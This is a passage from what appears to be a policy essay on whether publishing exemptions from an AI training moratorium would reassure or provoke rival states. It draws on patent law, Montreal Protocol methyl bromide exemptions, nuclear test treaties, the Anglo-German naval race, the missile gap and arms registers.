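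If the same held for AI, State A might slow its rivals by promising to publish what Developer X learns from its safety research, because they would have less reason to repeat the run. Publishing only the list of exemptions would not have this effect, because it doesn't commit State A to sharing results. The comparison with drug companies somewhat overstates the effect. A drug company that waits loses some months of patent protection, while a government that believes in a decisive race may think it would lose everything by waiting.

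### When competitors can read the method

Patents are a better test of what rivals do with technical detail, because a patent has to describe an invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. Before 2000, the American patent office kept applications secret until it granted them, which took about three and a half years on average. A law passed in 1999 required publication 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the idea in a letter to the Senate, arguing that it would harm inventors and hold back new inventions.

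Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimated the law's effects from 316,563 American patent applications filed between 1998 and 2003. They compared each one with a European application for the same invention, because Europe had always published applications after 18 months. Any change that appeared only in the American applications was therefore probably due to the law. The 2022 version estimated that the law brought disclosure forward by about two years, and the version published in 2023 estimated about one and a half.

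The Nobel laureates' fears don't seem to have come true. Later patents cited the American ones 14.7% more often over ten years, and the first citations came sooner. Inventions that were related but distant became more alike, which suggests that inventors were borrowing ideas. Near-identical inventions became less alike, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that they were avoiding work someone else had already done. Companies that had faced longer delays also spent more on research after the law, with an increase of 4% for a company whose patents were published about 16 months sooner.

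Some competitors paid to license what they read about. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that biomedical companies struck licensing deals about 10 months earlier once the law took effect, often soon after publication.

When competitors could see each other's methods, they copied parts of them, duplicated less work and, if anything, spent more. That might be good for medicine, but in a moratorium it would mean faster progress by everyone still allowed to train. The patent system also gives inventors protections that State A couldn't count on. An American inventor can claim royalties for use of the invention between publication and grant, and inventors who seek no foreign patents can opt out of early publication. If State B copied Developer X's training method, State A would have no court in which to sue.

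A register would risk revealing methods mainly if its entries were too detailed. An entry with a training run's size, date and purpose is unlikely to help anyone copy the work. Adding why the safety research needed 5×10²⁶ operations, what data it would use and how it differed from earlier work might reassure more people that the run was justified, but it would also start to disclose the method, as a patent does.

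### What rivals could find out anyway

Defenders of registers can reply that State B already knows most of this. It can photograph data centres, track chip sales, count job advertisements and test products once they are on sale. This partly answers the fear of revealing locations. As Vaynman notes of military bases, a state reveals nothing new by acknowledging a site that commercial satellites have already photographed.

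The reply is less convincing about plans. Satellites can't easily show whether the chips in a large, busy building are training a model or answering customers' questions. State B would learn from the register which to expect, and from what date.

The entry would also make State B's other information more useful. Suppose State B has tracked 200,000 H100s to Developer X's data centre. If the run uses all of them for the full 90 days, dividing 6.4×10¹⁹ operations a second among them gives 3.2×10¹⁴ each, about a third of the chip's theoretical peak. If State B had counted 130,000 chips, the figure would be about half. By combining satellite data with the register, State B could estimate how well Developer X's engineers run a cluster, which it couldn't do from either source alone, but it still wouldn't know what methods they use.

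Product launches are a poor substitute for the register here. A company usually wants customers to know about a new model, but a model trained for safety research may never go on sale, so the register might be the only public evidence that it exists.

How much a register entry reveals depends on who reads it. A major power with spy satellites and agents in the industry would probably learn little from one entry beyond the official purpose and the exact dates. A competing firm or a smaller government might not have known that the run was planned. But if State B already knew about the run, reading about it in a register could also do only a little to calm its fears.

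## Whether one exemption leads to more exemptions or to covert runs

State B can answer Developer X's run with one of its own, either openly, by obtaining a matching exemption, or in secret. The register might encourage either response, for different reasons.

### Why a rival asks for the same

State B may ask for a matching exemption because it fears falling behind. In that case it is reacting to the model that Developer X will own on 29 May, and it would react in much the same way if a spy had told it about the run. Publication causes this demand only if State B would otherwise have found out about the run too late or not at all.

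State B may also ask for an exemption because it thinks a limit should bind everyone equally, and publication matters more in that case. If State B's government learned of State A's exemption in confidence, it could choose not to respond. Once the exemption is public, State B's developers and opposition politicians can ask why their country must respect a limit that State A has relaxed. State B might then demand permission for a training run even though it has no plan to carry one out and lacks the chips to do so.

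An applicant may have wanted a large run all along, and a published exemption makes its request easier to argue for by giving it a precedent to cite. How much easier depends on the wording, since almost any developer could describe its work as "safety research". An entry explaining why a smaller model wouldn't be enough would be harder to copy, but it would reveal more of the method.

The three motives could produce identical letters, but they call for different replies. If State A cancelled the run, a rival motivated by fear or fairness would no longer have a reason to ask, while one that had always wanted a run would keep asking. Offering the rival an equally large run in two years might satisfy a demand for fairness but would do little to reduce fear.

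Suppose instead that State A grants the exemption secretly and State B finds out. State B must then guess how many other secret exemptions there are. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, which raises the risk. State B also can't complain publicly without hinting at how it found out, so it may prefer to give its own developer a secret exemption. Secrecy prevents some demands while it lasts, but the reaction is likely to be worse if the exemption is discovered.

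### The argument that publication leads to covert runs

On this argument, State B sees from the register that it is behind, expects a refusal if it asks for an exemption, and thinks it could train in secret without being caught. Suppose, for illustration, that a covert run is worth 10 to State B if undetected and −20 if detected. If the chance of getting caught is q, the run's expected value is 10(1 − q) − 20q, which is positive only if q is below a third.

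State B could apply openly instead. An approved run is worth 8, because inspectors slow it down, and a refused application is worth nothing. If q is 20%, the covert run is worth 4, so State B applies only if it puts the chance of approval above 50%. If q is 30%, the covert run is worth 1, and a 13% chance of approval is enough. Expecting a refusal is therefore a much weaker reason to run covertly when detection is fairly likely.

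The register could well lead State B to believe it is behind, even though one entry is weak evidence of who leads. If that belief raised the value of a covert run from 10 to 15, State B would accept up to a 43% risk of detection.

State B's reason to expect a refusal is less clear. A published exemption shows that a developer can get permission, and where each country has its own moratorium law, State B can exempt its own developer. The argument is stronger under a treaty like the MIRI draft, which requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a run. If another state vetoed State B's run while Developer X was training, State B would have a strong motive to stop asking for permission. Governments can also refuse their own firms, but a firm is less able than a state to keep a large project secret.

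The entry for Developer X doesn't make a covert run in State B harder to detect. State B would need a similar number of chips to match Developer X this year, and a run small enough to escape notice might not let it catch up. The penalty could also be far larger than 20, since the MIRI draft allows military strikes as a last resort.

Secret exemptions would give a cheating state a better excuse. If State B's inspectors find an unlisted run in a country that publishes all its exemptions, they have found a violation. If exemptions can be secret, the government can say it authorised the run and kept the details confidential for security reasons. If that excuse works half the time, the expected penalty in the example falls from 20 to 10, and a cheating state will accept a detection risk of up to 50% instead of 33%. With these numbers, allowing secret exemptions encourages cheating more than showing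 State B that it is behind does.

The excuse also fails if State A must tell State B about every exemption in confidence, so this argument supports notifying rivals but only partly supports publication. Even a complete list would not settle every case, because a government could still dispute how large a run was or who ordered it. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, used a civilian organisation as cover.

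### Twenty years of exemptions for a fumigant

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, provides an unusually complete record of what happens after governments publicly grant exemptions. One of the chemicals it restricts is methyl bromide, a toxic gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil before planting. The protocol required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015, with exemptions for "critical" uses.

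The same criteria applied to everyone. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use qualified only if going without methyl bromide would cause a significant market disruption and no feasible, acceptable alternative existed. A government nominated the uses it wanted to exempt, and an expert committee recommended approving all, part or none of the amount requested. The treaty's members then decided, and the UN Environment Programme still publishes their decisions in *Critical-use exemptions approved by Meetings of the Parties*.

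At a special meeting of the Montreal Protocol's parties in March 2004, thirteen developed countries asked for exemptions from the ban on methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying pesticide (Scoop, *13 Rich Countries Seek Exemption From Ban On Ozone-Destroying Pesticide*). The protocol had already cut developed countries to 30% of their 1991 levels, but the United States asked for 39% for 2005 and eventually got 37% (EPA, *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*). Brazil warned that requests on this scale could undermine developing countries' efforts to give up the chemical (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)*, 2004). The next month, a British minister told Parliament that excessive exemptions should not phase the chemical "back in" (Hansard, 2004).

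There were also signs that one request led to another. Californian strawberry growers asked the March meeting to adjust their exemption, and Spain asked for more for its own strawberries, though Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not say that one request prompted the other. The meeting approved Spain's request. Later that year the members granted over 2,600 more tonnes for 2005, according to Down To Earth (2004). New Zealand and Switzerland, not among the original thirteen, also requested exemptions for 2005, but for only about 62 tonnes between them.

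According to the news agency IPS, American millers complained that banning methyl bromide at home while other countries went on using it would move jobs abroad. They were objecting to developing countries' later deadline, which was a kind of public exemption.

Requests fell almost continuously after the first grants, though they should have grown if those grants had led to further demands. The table gives the totals for developed countries in tonnes, from *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a report by the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP).

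| Year of use | Requested | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 86% |
| 2006 | 15,618 | 13,418 | 86% |
| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 86% |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 84% |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 84% |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,867 | 96% |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 80% |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 | 86% |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 82% |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 100% |
| 2015 | 412 | 412 | 100% |
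| 2016 | 270 | 270 | 100% |

In every year shown after 2005, governments requested less in total than they had been granted for the year before. Israel, however, asked for 14% more for 2007 than for 2006 and got 10% more. The last request, for 2025, came from Canada, which wanted 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island.

Developing countries had ten years of published exemptions to cite when their own deadline arrived in 2015. Only Argentina, China and Mexico requested exemptions for 2015, and South Africa joined them for 2016. Their combined requests peaked at 505 tonnes, less than 3% of what developed countries had requested for 2005. By the deadline, developing countries had already replaced 91.5% of the uses covered by the ban, largely through projects paid for by the protocol's fund, other governments and their own budgets, so the precedent was of little use to them.

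The reviewers' direct cuts explain only part of the fall in requests, since from 2005 to 2016 the members approved at least 80% of what developed countries requested each year. Developing countries faced deeper cuts in some years and got only 66% of what they requested for 2015. Other rules probably mattered more. Governments had to submit plans for ending their critical uses and avoid increases except in unforeseen circumstances. When a government asked again, the committee started from the latest approved amount, so an earlier grant did more to limit the next one than to guarantee a minimum. But alternatives were improving over the same years, and nobody can say how fast requests would have fallen without the review.

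The protocol also exempts the same chemical when it is used to fumigate traded goods against pests, which allows a rough comparison. Governments report how much they use for this purpose, known as quarantine and pre-shipment use, but no committee has to approve it each year. According to TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026), this use came to about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, while critical-use requests had ended by 2026. Both sets of totals are public, so publication can't explain the difference. Annual review might explain it, but quarantine use is also harder to give up because importing countries often insist on fumigation.

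The unreviewed exemption also drew in work that other countries classified differently. Only the United States counts treating soil for nursery plants as quarantine use, and in 2009 this may have accounted for up to 1,476 tonnes of methyl bromide. Other countries had to justify the same work as a critical use, and they phased it out. If a moratorium reviewed applications for safety research closely but approved medical models with little scrutiny, more developers would probably claim a medical purpose.

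The published exemptions didn't show all stocks or uses of methyl bromide. American companies held nearly 13,000 tonnes in 2004, more than their government requested for the following year, but EPA didn't put that figure on its website until September 2006. TEAP also reports undeclared, unapproved uses and cites studies of China that found 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes of unexplained emissions a year. The source of these emissions is unknown, and there is no evidence that published exemptions caused them. But a fall in exemption requests doesn't prove that forbidden activity is falling at the same rate.

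The larger problem with the comparison is that a fumigant brings no strategic lead. A country that keeps using it may sell more strawberries, but its neighbours can wait a year for an alternative without fearing for their independence. The record is therefore good evidence that one exemption need not lead to ever more exemptions, but we can learn little from it about how a rival that fears falling behind would behave.

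### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Nuclear explosions brought a strategic lead even when their official purpose was civilian. From the late 1950s the United States studied peaceful uses for them, such as moving earth and releasing natural gas, and the Soviet Union later carried out more than a hundred such explosions. Because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, states without nuclear weapons could not be allowed to develop their own.

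Article V of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed the complaint about unequal treatment without granting a matching exemption. It promised states that gave up nuclear explosives access to any benefits of peaceful explosions. The nuclear powers would provide the explosions under international observation, without discrimination and without charging for research, but no state ever received one under this offer.

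India had refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory. In May 1974 it set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful explosion. Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists in charge, admitted in 1997 that it had been a bomb. India used a category that the superpowers had made respectable, which made their exemption a precedent even though the treaty did not bind India. The precedent probably supplied the justification more than the motive, because India's interest in a bomb had grown after its war with China in 1962 and China's first nuclear test in 1964.

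The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar worry about each other. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but either side could still have tested a larger weapon and called it a peaceful explosion. A companion treaty of 1976 therefore set the same limit for individual peaceful explosions and provided for observers at the largest group explosions. Both sides then had less to gain from mislabeling a weapons test, because calling it peaceful no longer allowed a larger single explosion.

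The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not come into force, went further and prohibited all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose. China had wanted to allow peaceful explosions, but settled for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider them if no member objects.

Negotiators couldn't separate peaceful nuclear explosions from weapons tests, so they ended up banning the peaceful ones too. These were easy to give up by then, because the United States had lost interest in them in the 1970s and the Soviet programme had ended in 1988. It would be harder to drop an exemption for safety research from a moratorium on AI training if the halt was meant to last until that research succeeded.

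### Common criteria and joint runs

Applying the same criteria to every applicant is the simplest way to address demands based on fairness or precedent. The methyl bromide committee tried to treat requests consistently within and between countries, while allowing for local conditions. An AI regime could do the same by requiring every applicant to show that smaller models could not answer its research question. But only a few developers could use a permission for 5×10²⁶ operations, so State B might still fall behind under equal rules.

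State A and State B could instead carry out the run together. Both would see the work as it happened, and neither could treat the other's exemption as a private advantage. But it would be hard to decide who keeps the finished model. If both states take a copy, two governments have a dangerous system instead of one, and if only State A keeps it, State B still has reason to worry. Under Article V, a country could have had a canal dug with nuclear explosives without learning how to build them, but the findings of a safety experiment may be harder to separate from the methods that produced the model. Other states could also ask for a joint run of their own.

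### Sharing results with those who abstain

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, contains the most developed proposal to compensate a rival for abstaining. It models two states, a leader and a laggard, that can each research AI in every period. A discovery brings ordinary benefits and might be the breakthrough that wins the race. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

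In the proposed bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both resume racing. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. There are also fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

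Whether both states cooperate depends on how many discoveries the leader is ahead. In one worked example, a state doing research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Both states cooperate only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more, the leader feels safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself.

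If the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4, the leader won't share at any gap. Higher stakes can therefore make a bargain possible, because the leader becomes willing to share with a rival that is further behind. If ordinary discoveries have little value, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up racing, with or without a deal, but if they are very valuable, no gap allows cooperation.

Paying the laggard to stop is sometimes less reliable than sharing technology with it. The gap grows while the laggard abstains, until the leader no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this won't stop in the first place. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race.

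In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can also do research in secret while continuing to receive the leader's discoveries. In some cases it gains by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, refuses to share. In others it does better by not cheating, for example when the breakthrough is probably far away or accidents are likely or very harmful. For some parameter values, it would not cheat even with no chance of getting caught, because it saves the money it would have spent on research and receives discoveries anyway. A low chance of detection is therefore not enough to make a covert run attractive.

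In the case of the register, State A might promise to share what Developer X learns about safety with State B, on condition that State B trains nothing above the limit. This would address fear of falling behind more directly than a matching exemption would, and with one large run instead of two. But State B would have to accept second place permanently. In the model, the leader keeps going until it reaches the breakthrough, so the deal would reduce the number of racers rather than create a moratorium. Stafford and Trager concede that a total ban on some research may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

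Stafford and Trager take the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. States without nuclear weapons objected to being permanently divided from those that had them, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries now have nuclear weapons, though about 40 could build them. They acknowledge that one historian disputes whether the treaty was such a bargain, and that some studies found states more likely to seek nuclear weapons after receiving civilian help. Another study found that after India's nuclear explosion, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, which persuaded some states to join.

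An AI version would face the same danger, since results that help State B make models safe might also help it make them powerful. The two governments would also need to agree roughly on how far apart they are. If State B thinks it is one discovery behind and State A thinks it is three ahead, each would rather race, even if the true gap is two. A list of training runs would do little to settle that disagreement.

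## What arms control history shows about public and confidential disclosure

Governments have told rivals about their weapons in published laws, speeches, public registers and confidential notices. The rivals reacted to what they learned and to what they thought was missing. They sometimes had fewer options once their own voters knew.

### A navy built to a published timetable

Before the First World War, Germany made its plans for building battleships public. Its Navy Bill of 1908 raised the rate from three large warships a year to four for the next four years, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). These would be dreadnoughts, a type named after a powerful new British battleship. Hansard's *House of Commons* (1910) records a British minister telling Parliament what the German fleet should contain in 1920, down to its 144 destroyers.

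The law set when Germany would start building its ships, but not how quickly it would finish them. On 13 October 1908, a Berlin newspaper reported that the navy had already assigned two battleships that it wasn't supposed to order until the following April. The British naval attaché, Captain Herbert Heath, soon confirmed this. More reports followed, which the historian Seligmann pieced together from British archives in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. After being refused entry to a shipyard in Danzig, a senior manager at the arms firm Vickers walked onto the ice in front of it and saw the beginnings of a battleship.

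In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that Britain no longer knew how fast Germany was building. The Admiralty had assumed Germany would have at most 13 dreadnoughts by spring 1912, but now expected 17 and thought 21 were possible. In his speech, recorded in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1909), McKenna asked for four dreadnoughts that year and permission to order parts for four more if necessary. The opposition wanted all eight at once, under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and Britain eventually built them all.

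Germany had only ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. Even without the four extra ships, Britain would have had 16.

At the end of March 1909, Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, admitted that he had promised the contracts for two ships early. He said he had wanted a better price and still expected delivery three years after April 1909. Neither ship entered service early. But Tirpitz had previously denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, and British officials no longer believed him. Admiral Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". Yet the Admiralty had probably heard an innocent explanation in August 1908, when Heath's predecessor apparently reported that Germany was bringing orders forward to keep its shipyards busy during a slump.

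German openness contributed to the mistake. Krupp, which made the navy's guns, often let foreign officers inspect its works, and British attachés accurately reported huge new workshops. They knew much less about the slow armour deliveries and late design changes that delayed German ships. The director of naval intelligence concluded that Germany could start eight or nine battleships a year, about twice the rate set in the law. State B could make a similar mistake by counting State A's chips without knowing that half of them had no electricity.

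It is harder to say how much of the British reaction came from publication. In a debate later that March, recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1909), the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, said that the German programme would eventually produce 33 dreadnoughts. He said Britain would have to build a stronger fleet in any case, and only the timing was uncertain. On his account, the published plan was enough to make Britain build, while suspicion about unpublished orders made it build sooner. Secrecy would probably have only delayed the reaction, because a country cannot hide a battleship for long.

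Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) argues against a small group of revisionist historians who deny that German building spurred the Royal Navy into action. One of them, Nicholas Lambert, suggested that the Admiralty exploited public fears to get money. But Seligmann found that senior officers expressed the same alarm in private letters and threatened to resign over it. An internal Admiralty publication still treated the early orders as fact in 1913, long after they could have helped win the argument for eight ships. This evidence makes it unlikely that the Admiralty simply invented the story, though officers can sincerely believe a story that also helps their budget.

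### Talks about exchanging information

Britain and Germany also discussed telling each other directly about their shipbuilding. Captain Hugh Watson, a new British attaché, promoted the idea in Berlin from August 1910 but went further than his government wanted. According to *Pulling Away from the Precipice* (Seligmann, 2024), the Foreign Office reprimanded him and the Admiralty disowned him. After the effort failed, Watson grew more suspicious of Tirpitz and his allies.

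Britain and Germany kept trying to agree on an exchange of information. In April 1911, Grey told Parliament that such an exchange could reduce spending if it removed distrust. William Peel, a member of Parliament, asked what use it would be when Germany refused to limit its fleet (Hansard, 1911). The next day McKenna announced that the two countries had agreed to the idea in principle (*Germany and Britain*, Evening Post, 1911). A year later Winston Churchill, McKenna's successor, said only that negotiations were in progress (Hansard, 1912).

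Peel had also asked whether the exchange would take place before or after the government presented its naval budget, and Hansard (1911) shows that the government couldn't tell him. The timing mattered because German law already set the number of ships to be built, while Britain decided on new ships every year. An exchange before the budget would have told Germany something new about British plans, but afterwards Germany could have read most of the same information in a newspaper. Britain would have gained more from an exchange about the progress of ships under construction, since its doubts were about how fast Germany was building.

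Britain and Germany also had less common ground than Grey's argument assumed. German leaders wanted their fleet to put pressure on Britain. In October 1911, one of Tirpitz's admirals predicted in *The Goals of the German Battle Fleet* (Capelle 1911) that Britain could not afford a permanent race and would have to seek an agreement. A government that hopes to gain from its rival's fear has little reason to relieve that fear. The reassurance argument assumes that both states would rather hold back, and it isn't clear that Germany wanted to before 1912.

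Public offers of restraint did no better. Churchill invited Germany three times to join Britain in a "holiday" from building battleships. The International Churchill Society (2015) presents this as an earnest attempt to stop the race, but 1914-1918-online dismisses the later talk of naval holidays as propaganda. German officials also struggled to tell a sincere offer from a speech for British voters. A pause would have preserved Britain's lead, so they had reason to refuse even if they thought Churchill meant it.

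### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in long-range missiles. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting in 1959 that one factory had produced 250 missiles in a year. American forecasts described what the Soviet Union might build more than what it had, and some predicted it would have 500 missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of U-2 spy plane photographs, but he was reluctant to publish secret intelligence to disprove it.

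Satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, provided better evidence. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, recalled in an interview with WGBH that Kennedy's officials had already found the missile gap to be "in our favor" by February or March. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told reporters so, which embarrassed the White House. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* recounts that Kennedy later joked on tape about being one of those who had spread the myth.

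The Kennedy administration kept building missiles after learning that the Soviet Union was behind. It sped up its missile programmes in March 1961 and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. The military had wanted more, so the better intelligence may have prevented an even larger build-up. The administration also had other reasons to keep building, since Congress expected the new president to keep his promises and the Soviet Union might have caught up later. Still, the episode is some evidence against the idea that accurate information will end a race that began with a false alarm.

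On 21 October 1961, Gilpatric told a business audience in Virginia that the United States could retaliate after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed* reports that officials had cleared his remarks "at the highest level". In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), he connected the speech with the Berlin crisis and with talks among America's allies. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the allies also received briefings with pictures, which American officials expected to reach Soviet intelligence.

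The pictures mattered because the speech proved little by itself. A memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian had advised the government to avoid any public suggestion of American inferiority, "no matter what substantive facts the review may reveal". A government following this advice would claim to be strong whether or not it was, so the claim is as weak a signal as a tidy list of exemptions.

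### Did the speech help to put missiles in Cuba?

Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. The speech showed him, his allies, his generals and everyone who had feared his threats that Washington knew too. His defence minister replied two days later that the threat "does not frighten us". The following May, Khrushchev decided to place shorter-range missiles in Cuba, from which they could reach much of the United States.

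Historians disagree about whether Gilpatric's speech contributed to the deployment of missiles in Cuba. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argue that American claims of superiority, together with missiles in Turkey and threats against Cuba, helped to provoke it. On this view, Gilpatric humiliated Khrushchev by making a private weakness public, and Khrushchev wanted to repair the damage quickly. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, using Soviet archives, put more weight on the danger of another American invasion of Cuba after the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he wanted to protect Cuba and that the missiles would also have evened up the balance of power.

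Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba seven months after Gilpatric's speech, and the American missile programme would have worried him even if Gilpatric had said nothing. The speech may have added to the pressure on him, but nobody has shown that he would have kept missiles out of Cuba without it. It also had the benefit of making Soviet threats over Berlin less frightening, since people now knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

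If State B's government had told the public that its developers were keeping up, a register entry could embarrass it in the same way and so add to the pressure at home for a matching exemption.

### A public register and a private exchange

The closest thing to a public register of exemptions is the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly created in December 1991. Iraq had bought large numbers of weapons before invading Kuwait in 1990, and supporters hoped publishing such purchases would give early warning of the next dangerous build-up. Governments report their imports and exports of seven types of weapon, including tanks, combat aircraft and warships. The League of Nations had earlier published an armaments yearbook. Its last edition came out in the summer of 1940, while the German army was overrunning France, according to World Politics Review's *The Decline of Security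 Transparency Is Making the World Less Safe*.

More than 90 governments reported in the register's first year and more than 120 at its peak around 2001, but by the late 2010s the number had fallen by more than half. Like the declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, the reports are voluntary and nobody inspects them. Many Arab governments stayed out, objecting that the register ignored nuclear weapons. China withheld its reports for about a decade because the United States had listed arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing does not recognise Taiwan as a country, so it objected to the entry regardless of how many weapons were listed.

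The register has one useful check, because an exporter may report a sale of tanks that the importer leaves out. But governments can choose whether to report weapons bought from domestic factories, so a state that makes its own tanks can more easily leave them out. A register of training runs would have the same weakness, because the largest developers train their models in their own countries. Chip sellers could fill part of the gap by reporting deliveries.

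There is no good evidence that the UN register has led any country to buy more or fewer weapons. The governments with the most to hide could stay out, and researchers already had other sources on arms sales. Acton observed that many supporters of nuclear transparency wanted it in order to hold the nuclear powers to their promises to disarm. A register can serve that purpose even if it doesn't reassure any rival.

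Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, by contrast, the public saw each side's weapon totals, but most of the details stayed between the governments. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. The two governments exchanged detailed lists of missiles, bombers and bases twice a year, and notified each other when particular weapons moved or changed status. They exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections before Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

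This arrangement gave military planners on each side information they could check. It did not remove the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the rival still saw the details that were kept from everyone else. The two governments accepted that exposure because each got the same access in return. State A gets no such access when it publishes a list on its own.

Confidentiality didn't protect the exchange from politics either. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after invading Ukraine. At the end of January 2023 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, and three weeks later President Putin announced the suspension. The accusation may have affected the timing, but the war is a much more likely cause. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits. In May 2023 the United States published its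 own totals and invited Russia to do the same, but Russia didn't. The treaty expired in February 2026.

In *No Losers*, Perkovich credits New START with making the competition more stable and predictable. That is plausible, but the treaty combined confidential data with inspectors and a legal limit, and the UN register has none of these. Comparing the two therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to confidentiality.

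India and Pakistan give each other lists of their nuclear facilities but don't publish them. Under an agreement negotiated in 1988, they promise not to attack those facilities, and they have exchanged the lists every January since 1992, through several military crises. Neither country inspects the other's sites. Both have kept building nuclear weapons, so the exchange has not slowed the arms race.

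### When exposing a cheat weakens the rule

*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, argues that publicly accusing a government of breaking a rule can do harm even when the accusation is true. The paper draws on records of American policy towards countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. Governments keep to a rule partly because they believe that others do, and a public accusation makes them all aware at once that somebody is cheating. Those that were already in doubt may prepare to cheat too, and politicians who never liked the rule have a new argument against it. A government that discovers a violation may therefore do better to keep it quiet and put pressure on the violator in private.

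The assurance game with a threshold of two-thirds shows how this could work. Suppose State B thinks there is a 70% chance that State A will show restraint, so it keeps to the moratorium. It then reads that a third country, State C, has carried out a covert training run. If this lowers State B's confidence in State A to 60%, State B will race, even though State A has done nothing.

Carnegie and Carson were writing about violations, whereas a register lists runs that a government has permitted. But the register would make violations easier for outsiders to identify. Anyone could compare the list with satellite pictures, so a newspaper could report an undeclared data centre before any government had decided how to respond. State A and State B could then no longer settle the matter quietly, though they might have misused that option to ignore inconvenient violations.

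Arms control treaties have both survived and collapsed after public accusations of violations. In the 1980s the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Soviet Union eventually admitted it and dismantled the radar, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile prohibited by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, and that treaty collapsed in 2019. Soviet leaders wanted better relations by the late 1980s, while Russian leaders in the 2010s had less interest in them, so publicity alone did not decide either outcome.

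Carnegie and Carson suggest a middle course between secrecy and public disclosure. A government often won't publish evidence of cheating because that would expose its spies or satellites, but it may give the evidence to an international body that can keep it secret. Under a moratorium, State B could show inspectors why it suspected a covert training run without making its evidence public. Both sides would have to trust the inspectors, which Iraq had good reasons not to do in the 1990s.

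### Promises made in front of voters

The opposite argument is that publication strengthens a promise. James Fearon, another political scientist, proposed in 1994 that leaders who make a public commitment and then back down suffer politically at home. Because rivals can see this, they have more reason to believe the commitment. If State A publishes that Developer X must stop on 29 May, its opposition and journalists can ask on 30 May whether the chips are idle, which they would not know to do if the promise were confidential.

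Later research has given the idea mixed support. In survey experiments, people think less of a president who makes a threat and then backs down. But historians who looked for the effect in real crises found few cases in which it clearly mattered, partly because leaders avoid such definite threats. The effect is also weaker in countries where nobody can safely criticise the government.

Public promises can also commit a government to the wrong thing. In 1909 the British opposition used ministers' own words against them. Arthur Lee, who opened the censure debate, quoted Grey's warning that there was "no half-way house" between safety and ruin at sea. He also reminded the government that it had accepted the two-power standard, under which the Royal Navy should match the next two strongest navies combined. These statements made it harder to build fewer ships. German law also made this harder,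 by committing later parliaments to replace old ships on schedule.

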